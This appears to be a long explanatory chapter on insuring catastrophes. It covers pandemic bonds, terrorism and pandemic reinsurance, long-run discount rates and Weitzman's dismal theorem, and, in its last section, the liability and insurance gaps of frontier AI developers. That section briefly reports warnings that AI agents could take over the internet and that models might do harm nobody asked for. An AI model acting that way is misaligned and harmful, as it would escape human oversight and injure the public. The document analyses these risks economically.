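Covid met the conditions for a payout at the end of March 2020. The company that checked the data confirmed this in mid-April, more than a month after the World Health Organization had called the outbreak a pandemic. Holders of the riskier bonds lost everything, and holders of the safer class lost about a sixth of their investment. Together, the bonds and swaps paid $196 million to 64 of the world's poorest countries, or about $3 million each.

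The Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out nothing because almost all the deaths were in one country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in 2019 that the bonds' payout conditions would release money too late to help contain an outbreak. Investors want strict conditions that nobody can dispute, and looser ones would have meant more frequent payouts and higher yields. But money helps most in the first weeks of an epidemic, when the death count is still low. In 2020 the World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue. The Pandemic Fund, which it has hosted since 2022, gives countries grants to prepare for outbreaks but does not insure against them.

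### Why a pandemic is harder to cover than a bomb

After an attack on New York, an insurer still receives premiums from customers in Chicago and Munich, but in a pandemic customers in all three cities claim at once. In the wildfire example, the insurer made cover affordable by spreading its policies over 100 separate canyons. Even the largest global insurer cannot spread pandemic risk this way.

A pandemic also reduces the value of the assets insurers hold to pay for it. American share prices fell by 34 percent between 19 February and 23 March 2020. In the first quarter of 2020, American property and liability insurers lost about $76 billion of capital, or 9 percent, before they had paid much for Covid. An insurer that needs $100 billion after a 9 percent loss must start with about $110 billion. Its investors will demand a higher return for pandemic risk than for hurricane risk, since they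 would lose money on the pandemic cover just as their other investments fell.

However, share prices had recovered by August 2020. An insurer that could borrow could have waited for the recovery, so this part of the problem is timing.

The size of a pandemic loss also depends on government decisions. A government might keep businesses closed for longer if it knew that insurers would pay, whereas insurance does not affect a hurricane's path. Past pandemics are a poor guide to how governments will act, because the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 led to few closures. An insurer in 2018 could study a disease closely and still not know how governments would respond to it.

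Government orders caused less of the damage than this suggests. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare neighbouring American areas under different rules in the spring of 2020. Customer visits to businesses fell by 60 percent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Most people stayed away because they feared infection. This is only partly reassuring for insurers, because fear is no easier to predict than government decisions, and some of the cover in British insurance policies depended on official orders.

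### Two plans for America, and neither became law

In May 2020 Carolyn Maloney, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modelled on the terrorism programme. Insurers could choose whether to take part. The government would pay 95 percent of their losses above a deductible, up to a total of $750 billion a year.

Marsh and several business groups supported the bill, but the main insurers' associations did not want to cover even the remaining 5 percent. On $750 billion of losses, that share would be $37.5 billion on top of their deductibles. They argued that private companies could not insure pandemics, and proposed that the government sell protection itself, with insurers doing administrative work but bearing no risk. A business would buy the protection in advance and, as soon as the president declared an emergency, receive up to 80 percent of its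 payroll and other running costs for three months.

Neither plan became law, partly because of the quarrel over who should bear the loss. Another reason was probably that Congress had already begun giving businesses money whether or not they had insurance. Its Paycheck Protection Program eventually lent about $800 billion to small firms and forgave most of the loans. An owner who had just received such a loan had little reason to lobby for a scheme that charged premiums.

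Large companies can still buy specialised epidemic cover, usually with a low limit, but an ordinary restaurant has no equivalent of the terrorism programme. Britain tried a narrow version in September 2021, when the government agreed to reinsure live events against cancellation because of Covid restrictions. Organisers paid 5 percent of the insured costs for this cover. Few bought it, and the scheme closed after a year.

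### Does a public promise drive out private cover?

George Priest, a law professor at Yale, argued against government insurance in *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss* (1996). In Priest's account, private insurers use risk-based premiums, deductibles and refusals to cover some activities to reduce losses as well as spread them. Governments struggle to do this because voters resent high premiums and expect help after a disaster whatever the policy says. Public insurance therefore tends to increase the total damage. American flood insurance, which has long underpriced policies in dangerous places, fits this description well.

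Under the terrorism programme, owners can have little financial incentive to protect their buildings. At $27 per $1 million, the owner of a $500 million tower pays a premium of $13,500 a year. Barriers and guards might cost $200,000 a year, and even if they removed the danger entirely, they could save the owner no more than the $13,500. The premium may be low simply because attacks are rare. But the government also charges insurers nothing in advance for carrying most of the risk of the largest attacks, and competition probably passes some of that saving on to the owner.

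Lakdawalla and Zanjani argue, by contrast, that subsidising terrorism insurance could be useful. Guards at one tower may only send attackers to the next, so an owner who pays for protection can increase the danger to neighbours. Cheap insurance makes owners less inclined to overspend on this kind of defence. The argument doesn't apply to floods, because no one chooses which house a flood hits. It is also weaker for measures such as stronger glass, which limit the harm from an attack wherever it happens.

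Jeffrey Brown and colleagues (2004) studied how share prices responded to thirteen events leading up to the 2002 Act. If the Act had solved a serious problem for builders, banks and property companies, their shares should have risen on good news about it, but they mostly fell. One of the study's explanations is that investors expected the Act to get in the way of better private solutions. Another is that they expected less government aid after an attack. This evidence is limited, because share prices move for many reasons and the study covers only thirteen events.

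Later experience suggests that private insurers could bear more than they first said. Congress has raised the threshold for federal payments from $5 million to $200 million in losses, and insurers' deductibles have grown with their premiums. The Federal Insurance Office has seen no disruption from the changes that began in 2015. Some insurers also sell terrorism policies with no federal support. These numbered 3,865 in 2025, with $212 million in premiums, a quarter of the market for policies that cover terrorism alone.

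That is still tiny compared with a $59 billion loss. Reinsurers cover more terrorism risk than they did in 2002, but this business has grown more slowly than natural-disaster reinsurance, and the office concludes that private companies could not absorb the whole risk. Its evidence comes largely from insurers, brokers and property owners, who all benefit from the programme. A trade group for mutual insurers warned it that, with much higher deductibles, providing terrorism cover could bankrupt all but the largest firms. That is a reason to raise deductibles slowly, or only for large insurers, but it does not show that the present level is right.

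Jaffee and Russell propose that the government lend money to insurers after a disaster rather than give it to them. This would answer part of Priest's objection, because insurers who must repay a loan still have reason to charge for risk. The American surcharges already resemble such a loan after a mid-sized attack, except that every commercial policyholder pays them, including those who took precautions or were never likely targets. Pool Re goes further by paying for its guarantee before any attack.

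Governments may spend public money on pandemic losses even without a public scheme. Trout lists the prospect of a government bailout among the distortions that make firms less careful, and the loans of 2020 must have made another bailout seem more likely. The loans were also poorly targeted. David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders.

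A scheme agreed in advance could target its payments better and charge for the risk. If a pandemic that used up $750 billion of cover had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the expected cost would be $15 billion a year. That is 4.6 percent of the $327 billion that American businesses paid in 2025 for the types of insurance in the terrorism programme, or about twice the percentage that terrorism cover usually adds to a premium. Many firms would decline to pay it, as they declined to buy PathogenRx, and would count on another rescue. To collect their premiums, a government would have to make the cover compulsory or convince them that it would let them fail next time.

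## Century-long leases, climate damage and the price of the distant future

Most insurance lasts a year or a few years, so the people who pay for it can expect to be alive if the disaster comes. But some of the carbon dioxide that a power station releases today will still be warming the planet in 200 years, when everyone who now buys its electricity or owns its shares will be dead. Hardly anyone sells protection that lasts that long, and economists disagree about how much people today should pay for it.

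### Why contracts rarely outlast a career

A century-long contract needs a seller who will still exist when it ends. An insurer with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 years. Governments are not always safer. Argentina sold $2.75 billion of 100-year bonds in 2017 and defaulted on its foreign debt less than three years later.

The people who would sign such a contract also have little to gain from it. A manager who buys protection against a loss in 2126 will have retired long before anyone sees the benefit, and shareholders and voters judge results much sooner.

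People who are not yet born cannot trade. The American economist Paul Samuelson explored the consequences in 1958 with a model of overlapping generations. In a simple version, people work when young, depend on others when old, and produce goods that cannot be stored. Workers would give up part of their output in return for support in old age, but today's retired people will never be able to repay them, and the people who could support them later have not been born. No trade takes place, even though everyone could gain if each generation supported the one before. Samuelson's remedies were a public pension or money, which the young accept from the old in exchange for goods because they expect the next generation to accept it from them.

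People living in 2226 might likewise be glad to pay for lower emissions today. A government can make part of that trade for them by borrowing to cut emissions, which leaves later taxpayers with both the debt and a cooler climate. Private owners can also make investments that mature after their deaths if they can sell them in the meantime. A 70-year-old may plant an oak wood because someone will buy the half-grown trees, expecting to resell them later. The climate of 2226 cannot be sold this way because nobody owns it.

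Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave the problem its name in finance in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015), a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London. He argued that the worst effects of climate change will come after the period most decision-makers consider, so the present generation has no direct incentive to prevent them. Central banks set interest rates with about the next two years in mind, and look perhaps a decade ahead when they try to prevent financial crises. By the time climate change threatens the financial system, it may be too late to stop it.

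Insurers protect themselves by selling short policies, which let them raise the price or withdraw the next year, but their customers have no such protection. Suppose the yearly chance of a storm destroying a $300,000 house rises from 1 percent to 3 percent over thirty years. One-year policies, renewed each year, would pay for the storm damage but not for the tripled premium or the fall in the house's value. Carney described places in the Caribbean where mortgage lending dried up and property values collapsed after households could no longer get private cover.

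Carney wanted companies to publish their emissions and their plans for a low-carbon economy. This information helps investors prepare for a carbon tax that might arrive within ten years, but it gives them no reason to care about damage that happens after they sell their shares.

### How discounting shrinks a distant loss

Economists use a discount rate to compare costs at different dates. At a yearly rate *r*, a loss *L* that will happen in *T* years counts today as *L / (1 + r)^T*. A $1 trillion loss in 200 years is worth about $0.4 billion today at 4 percent and $19 billion, almost fifty times as much, at 2 percent.

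The usual starting point for choosing a discount rate is the Ramsey rule, *r = δ + μg*. Here *δ* is impatience, or how much people prefer a benefit merely because it comes sooner, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *μ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants are much richer than we are, an extra dollar will mean less to them.

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set *δ* close to zero because he held that people born later matter as much as people alive now. This gave a discount rate of about 1.4 percent, which values the trillion-dollar loss at $62 billion today. William Nordhaus of Yale objected that private capital earned 4 to 6 percent a year. If that return lasted, society could help its descendants more by investing in ordinary businesses and leaving them the proceeds than by making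 climate investments that earned less. But nobody has set up a fund that will reliably pay the people harmed by the climate in 2226. Market returns also reflect only the preferences of people now alive, including any fear that humanity will die out before the investments pay off.

### Why doubt about the rate lowers it

In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the discount rate has a surprising effect. Suppose the right rate is either 1 or 7 percent, with even odds. It might seem natural to use the average, 4 percent. Weitzman averaged the present values instead. The table does this for a loss of $1 million:

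| Years ahead | Value today at 1% | Value today at 7% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905,000 | $508,000 | $707,000 | 3.5% |
| 50 | $608,000 | $34,000 | $321,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $370,000 | $1,150 | $185,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $137,000 | $1 | $68,000 | 1.35% |

At 200 years the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing, so the average is about half the value at 1 percent. The effective rate moves closer to the lowest rate that might be right as the loss gets further away.

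The French economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the same reasoning seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. If someone invests a dollar today at one of these two rates, most of its average value in 200 years comes from the 7 percent case, and the effective rate rises to about 6.6 percent. In 2010, Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle by showing that the rate falls with time towards its lowest possible value once the calculation allows for how rich or poor people will be in each case.

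For the effective discount rate to fall over longer horizons, the actual rate must also stay where it settles. If a coin toss chose between 1 and 7 percent each year, the high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would be about 3.9 percent at every horizon.

How far the discount rate should fall therefore depends on how long periods of weak growth last. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary booms and slumps were too small and brief to make much difference to the rate. It fell clearly only when they allowed for the possibility of growth settling at a lower level for a very long time, and even then it fell by just 0.75 percentage points over a century.

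They recommended a rate of 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 percent for years 76 to 125. They advised against using a standard rate beyond year 125, because small errors compound into enormous ones. For projects that do the most good in a disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic, they proposed 1.5, 1 and 0.75 percent for the same periods, because an extra pound is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor. One of Arrow's contingent claims similarly costs more if it pays in a bad year. A benefit of £1 billion in 100 years would be worth £78 million today under the ordinary schedule and £339 million under the disaster schedule.

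In autumn 2026 the government cut its main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

### The dismal theorem

Arguments about the discount rate assume that someone can calculate the expected damage. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this may be impossible for the worst outcomes.

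In the standard model, an extra unit of consumption is worth *C^(−η)* to people in the future, where *C* is their consumption relative to today's and *η* is the same parameter as *μ* in the Ramsey rule. If *η* is 2, the unit is worth 4 times as much in a world half as rich as it is today, and 16 times as much in a world a quarter as rich. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the most that people should give up today to deliver one certain unit to the future is *β × E[C^(−η)]*, where *β* allows for impatience and *E* is the average over all possible outcomes.

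Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that climate change halves world consumption. The table compares two assumptions about worse outcomes. In one, each further halving is one-eighth as likely as the last, and in the other it is one-third as likely. Each contribution is the probability multiplied by the value of the extra unit.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Contribution if each step is 8 times less likely | Contribution if each step is 3 times less likely |
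|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.020 | 0.053 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| All steps together | | 0.08 | no limit |

An analyst can ignore the most extreme outcomes and still get nearly the right answer under the first assumption, but the answer under the second depends almost entirely on outcomes nobody has ever seen.

Weitzman showed that learning from limited data leads to the second kind of case. People have to use a short record to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and that record can never rule out a much wider spread. Allowing for this gives the distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. In Weitzman's model the fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, so after consumption has halved many times, another halving is almost as likely as the last,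 while the value of an extra unit of consumption keeps multiplying. The average value of an extra unit is then infinite. Discounting the future for impatience doesn't change this, because any fraction of an infinite sum is still infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

To show the problem might be real, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. After making a rough allowance for gases that thawing soils would release, he estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude, and later research suggests they are too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the warming from a doubling very probably between 2 and 5°C, though that range leaves out some of the slow releases that Weitzman included.

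An infinite answer cannot guide policy, so Weitzman had to assume a limit on how bad things could get. The result then depends on that limit, or equivalently on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own extinction. Nobody knows that amount, but it is probably very large. Weitzman (2011) later said he was much more attached to the basic ideas about catastrophic risk than to the formal theorem.

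Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions: the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of extreme outcomes must fall slowly enough. Fat tails alone are not enough, as the column that sums to 0.08 illustrates.

Because of the first assumption, Weitzman's model has the odd implication that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 1 in 10 billion, or a billion times smaller still. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of catastrophe when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

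Nordhaus also tested the second assumption against past collapses in consumption caused by wars and depressions, and found that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is only partly reassuring, because those countries could trade with and borrow from others that were doing better, which would not be possible in a worldwide collapse.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem leaves out policy. If no affordable measure could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between measures. But the same reasoning also implies that extreme warming should affect climate policy, because lower emissions make it less likely.

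Even on Nordhaus's view, rare outcomes can greatly affect the result. Ordinary insurance can't cover them because the insurer would be ruined along with its customers. Cutting emissions is the nearest substitute, and it must be paid for in advance.

### What home buyers pay for the next century

It is hard to infer from most asset prices how much people value the distant future, because those prices combine near and distant income. British and Singaporean homes are an exception. Buyers can often choose between a freehold, which lasts forever, and a leasehold, the right to live in a home or rent it out for a fixed term, commonly 99, 125 or 999 years. Leasehold buyers pay almost the whole price at the start and can sell the remaining years. In Britain, 97 percent of apartments are leaseholds, according to NBER's *Estimates of Long-Term Yields from UK Housing Markets*.

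If a freehold costs £500,000 and an identical home with a 100-year lease costs £440,000, the market value of all rent after the first century is £60,000. In a simple model, this price gap as a share of the freehold price is *e^(−(r − g)T)*, where *r* is the discount rate, *g* the growth rate of rents and *T* the length of the lease. With a cautious 6.5 percent return on housing and rent growth of 2 percent, the gap for a 100-year lease should be about 1 percent, or £5,500 on this home.

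In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2014), Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel found a much larger price gap between leaseholds and freeholds. They used home sales in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013, and allowed for differences in size, location and other features. Homes with 100-year leases sold for 10 to 15 percent less than similar freeholds, and those with 125 to 150 years left sold for 5 to 8 percent less. Homes with leases of more than 700 years sold for the same as freeholds. These results imply that buyers discount rents more than a century away at less than 2.6 percent a year. That ceiling is higher than Stern's rate but well below Nordhaus's 4 to 6 percent.

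Tenants paid the same rent for freehold and leasehold homes, which suggests that better quality doesn't explain the higher price of freeholds. Buyers don't seem to be paying extra for the word "freehold" either, since freeholds sold for no more than homes on 700-year leases. Giglio and colleagues also found no sign that leasehold homes took longer to sell or attracted different buyers.

Twelve years later, the first outside replication, Silva and Szumilo's *Rates of discount past* (2026), raised a more serious doubt. It used newly public British records for the same years and places and reproduced the basic pattern. But the pattern vanished when they allowed for the original length of each lease or compared only homes in the same building. Similar checks had made no difference in the original study. Perhaps developers who sold long leases had put up better buildings. However, flats in one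 building often have leases of similar length, so comparing only those flats may leave too little variation to show an effect.

*Dynamics of the long-term housing yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by studying owners who extended their leases. An extension adds years only at the end of the old lease and leaves the building unchanged, so the rise in the flat's price measures the value of those distant years. The inferred yield, roughly the discount rate minus rent growth, fell from about 5 percent in the early 2000s to 2.7 percent in 2024.

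*The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt, 2017) used older London sales, from before leaseholders had a right to extend their leases. The discount rate again fell with distance and was around 3 percent at 100 years after subtracting rent growth. Giglio and colleagues' price gaps imply a rate of about 2 percent. In both studies, buyers care more about the next century than ordinary returns on housing would suggest, but a difference of one percentage point changes the present value of a loss 200 years away about sevenfold.

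Governments also cannot apply the discount rate for houses directly to climate policy. Rents tend to be high when the economy does well, so investors want extra return for holding property. Measures that prevent a climate disaster should carry a lower rate, like the pandemic projects in the British review. In later work on climate risk, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel treated 2.6 percent as the upper limit on the long-run discount rate for such measures.

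### Houses below the future tideline

Lease prices show how buyers value distant rent, and coastal home prices can show whether they also notice a distant loss. If the sea were certain to destroy a house in 80 years, its price should be about 20 percent lower at a discount rate of 2 percent net of rent growth, but less than 3 percent lower at 4.5 percent.

*Disaster on the Horizon*, by Asaf Bernstein, Matthew Gustafson and Ryan Lewis (2019), found that American homes that would flood if the sea rose six feet sold for about 7 percent less than similar homes at the same distance from the beach. Even exposed homes not projected to flood for almost a century sold for 4 percent less. Rents did not differ, which suggests that the exposed homes were no worse to live in.

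Justin Murfin and Matthew Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, found that the risk had little or no effect on house prices. They were concerned that low-lying homes differ from higher ones in ways unrelated to future sea levels, so they used the fact that land is sinking along some parts of the coast and rising along others. The sea can therefore be expected to reach two houses at very different times even if they stand equally high above today's tides, yet the prices of such houses were much the same.

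Each method has a weakness. Tenants do not pay to repair the building, so the discount Bernstein and colleagues found could partly reflect existing flooding even though rents are equal. Murfin and Spiegel's test depends on buyers knowing how fast the ground under a street is sinking, and few do. A family worried by a flood map might offer less for either of two houses, without knowing that the ground under one is sinking faster.

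Buyers also disagree about the danger. Markus Baldauf, Lorenzo Garlappi and Constantine Yannelis (2020) found that homes likely to end up under water sold for less where more residents believed in climate change. The average discount along a coast can therefore be large or small depending on what its residents believe.

Prices may respond late as well. In *Neglected No More* (2020), Keys and Mulder found that the number of home sales in Florida's most exposed coastal communities fell by 16 to 20 percent relative to safer ones between 2013 and 2018, while prices in the two groups moved together. Relative prices fell only afterwards, by about 5 percent. Some buyers had apparently become wary years before sellers would accept less, which price data alone would not have shown.

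Newer evidence mostly suggests that climate risk has some effect on prices. Giglio and his co-authors found that when the share of property listings mentioning climate risks doubled, homes in flood zones lost 2 to 3 percent of their value relative to other homes. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues found higher long-term yields where long-run climate risk was greater, meaning that buyers there paid less for distant years. In the bond market, Marcus Painter (2020) found that American counties exposed to sea-level rise paid more to borrow for long periods but not for short ones.

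Such discounts give owners a reason to raise a house or build elsewhere, but they do not make the people whose emissions cause sea level rise pay for it.

### Are companies too short-sighted?

Many critics think that companies neglect even the next few years. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 American financial executives. To meet an earnings target, about 80 percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value. The questions were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

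If stock-market pressure causes this behaviour, private companies should invest more than listed ones. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found this in a sample of American firms matched by size and industry. Listed firms also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. But Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) found in American tax returns that listed firms invested more relative to their assets, largely because they spent more on research. The two studies measure investment differently, and companies that need a lot of capital may choose to list.

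Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that corporate short-termism is a large problem. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he noted that critics had been complaining about it since around 1980. If companies had neglected the future all that time, their profits should have suffered by then, but profits were close to record highs. Investors also pay high prices for young companies that lose money, such as Amazon, which listed in 1997 and made no full-year profit until 2003. Venture capitalists, who fund such companies earlier, should have earned exceptional returns if everyone else were ignoring long-term projects, but on the whole they had not.

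High profits are weaker evidence than the valuations, because profits can also rise when companies face less competition. The valuations show that investors will wait ten or fifteen years for a large gain, but not that managers of mature companies always resist the temptation to hit this quarter's target.

Both sides are arguing about years or decades. Suppose a company's profits grow by 3 percent a year and investors discount them at 8 percent. About 62 percent of the company's value then comes from profits more than ten years away, but only 9 percent comes from those more than fifty years away and less than 1 percent from those more than a century away. Even an investor who is patient by ordinary standards can therefore have almost no financial interest in what happens in 2126.

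Shareholders also collect the distant profits that Kaplan describes, but much of the distant harm falls on other people. The same investors may wait fifteen years for an oil field to pay off yet ignore the wells it will leave unplugged and the warming it will cause.

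## Frontier AI developers and who would pay for a catastrophe today

The worst climate damage will fall on people who are not yet born, but some people in the AI industry expect AI's dangers within a few years. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a warning that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave in September 2026. He said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (programs that act on their own) that could take over the entire internet. Today's managers and shareholders would still be around for such a disaster, but they might do too little to prevent it because other people would bear most of the loss.

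### The argument that frontier AI is an unpriced hazard

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The argument that they do not pay for the danger they create has four steps:

1. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Someone might use a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or a model might do harm that nobody asked for. Most of the victims would have no contract with the developer.
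2. The company with the best model stands to gain a great deal, so delaying a release to make it safer is expensive.
3. Victims may be unable to prove that the developer was at fault.
4. Insurers do not cover the worst outcomes, so developers pay no premium that reflects them.

The first and third steps limit what a developer can expect to pay in damages. If a catastrophe causes harm *h*, the developer has assets *y*, and courts would hold it liable with probability *q*, the expected payment is *q × min(y, h)*. This formula adds uncertainty about the verdict to the judgment-proof model.

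Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $20 billion in lost business and cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. The delay would prevent $30 billion in expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But a developer worth $1.75 trillion can lose no more than that. Even if it were certain to lose everything in the catastrophe, the delay would reduce its expected losses by only about $5 billion, so it would release the model now. If it had a one-in-five chance of losing everything and otherwise lost nothing, the reduction would be about $1 billion.

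### Could a trillion-dollar company pay?

In 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were having trouble finding insurance, investors had put $60 billion into OpenAI and $32 billion into Anthropic, according to Semafor. Both companies are now worth far more than those sums. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

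The table compares Anthropic's value with the cost of some earlier disasters. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before it sold the shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Disaster | Cost | Cost ÷ market value | Cost ÷ cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E's wildfires, 2017 and 2018 | $30 billion | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001, insured losses | $59 billion | 0.03 | 0.5 |
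| Fukushima | $160 billion | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Covid in the United States | $16 trillion | 9 | 122 |

A company worth $1.75 trillion could therefore pay for many disasters that ruined or nearly ruined smaller firms. Covid was far more costly. In October 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated its cost at $16 trillion, assuming the pandemic would end within about a year. Roughly half of that is lost output, and the rest is the value they placed on deaths, lasting illness and damage to mental health. A court would not award the full amount, because American judges usually refuse damages for purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost custom, when the defendant did not injure the claimant or damage the claimant's property. So even a developer with unlimited money might pay for only part of the harm from an engineered pandemic.

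Market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it depends on profits that investors expect years from now. A company can pay compensation from those profits if its business survives. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP's shares lost about half their value, but the company went on to pay more than $60 billion by selling assets and drawing on later profits. It could do so because people still wanted oil and governments let it keep producing. A developer whose model had helped to kill thousands of people might have to withdraw the model, and governments might not let it release another.

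Suppose a developer has a market value of $1.75 trillion, $200 billion in cash and long contracts for computing power. A disaster then does $1 trillion of harm and makes its business worthless. When the developer stops paying for computing power, its suppliers claim $400 billion for lost business. If suppliers and victims rank equally in bankruptcy, they share $200 billion against $1.4 trillion of claims and receive about 14 cents on the dollar. The victims get only $143 billion, although the company was worth more than the total harm the day before the disaster. These figures are not far from real ones. Anthropic's share sale raised roughly $81 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at about $800 billion.

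Anthropic's share price has also swung widely without any disaster. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion. Five days later they were trading below their $83 IPO price (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 before closing at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). The fall from the opening price to the low erased about $680 billion of market value in under two weeks.

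Liability gives developers no financial reason to avoid human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Managers and shareholders have a strong personal reason to avoid it, because they would die with everyone else. But that self-interest covers only their own lives, and they take the other eight billion people into account only as far as conscience requires.

### What Anthropic told its investors

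American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe what could go wrong. By Ortutay's count, Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to these risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it act with little supervision.

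Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic's existing policies may already be too small (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*), and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit (Sellers, 2026). In a catastrophe, those parties might compete with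 the victims for the same money.

The prospectus supports the claim that caution puts a developer at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests showed a problem, and that it could lose customers and its competitive position as a result. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI.

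These warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk, but rarely one that listed too many, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most safety problems as routine. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers dangers to shareholders at length and dangers to the public hardly at all, and calls for a second prospectus on dangers to the public. Investors can respond to the warnings by paying less for the shares, but people who might die in an engineered pandemic have no comparable option.

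Anthropic's legal form is meant to partly address this problem. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Directors who took this duty seriously might accept the three-month delay in the earlier example even though it lost the company money. But under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce the duty, and victims get no extra claim on the company. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

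### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurers withdrew terrorism and pandemic cover after paying for a disaster, but some are withdrawing AI cover before paying for one. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use three standard exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote them for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Another applies only to wrongs such as defamation, and the third only to a firm's products and finished work.

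These exclusions are optional for insurers, so their existence does not show how many policies now exclude AI. They matter more to businesses that use AI than to the companies that develop it. A hospital whose AI system harms patients may find that neither its own insurer nor the developer's will pay.

New companies have begun to fill the gap. Trout lists Armilla, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where he works. Their policies mostly cover failures a business using AI might expect, such as a chatbot that gives customers false information or an agent that leaks private data. Armilla has offered limits of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. A $50 million policy would cover 0.005 percent of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

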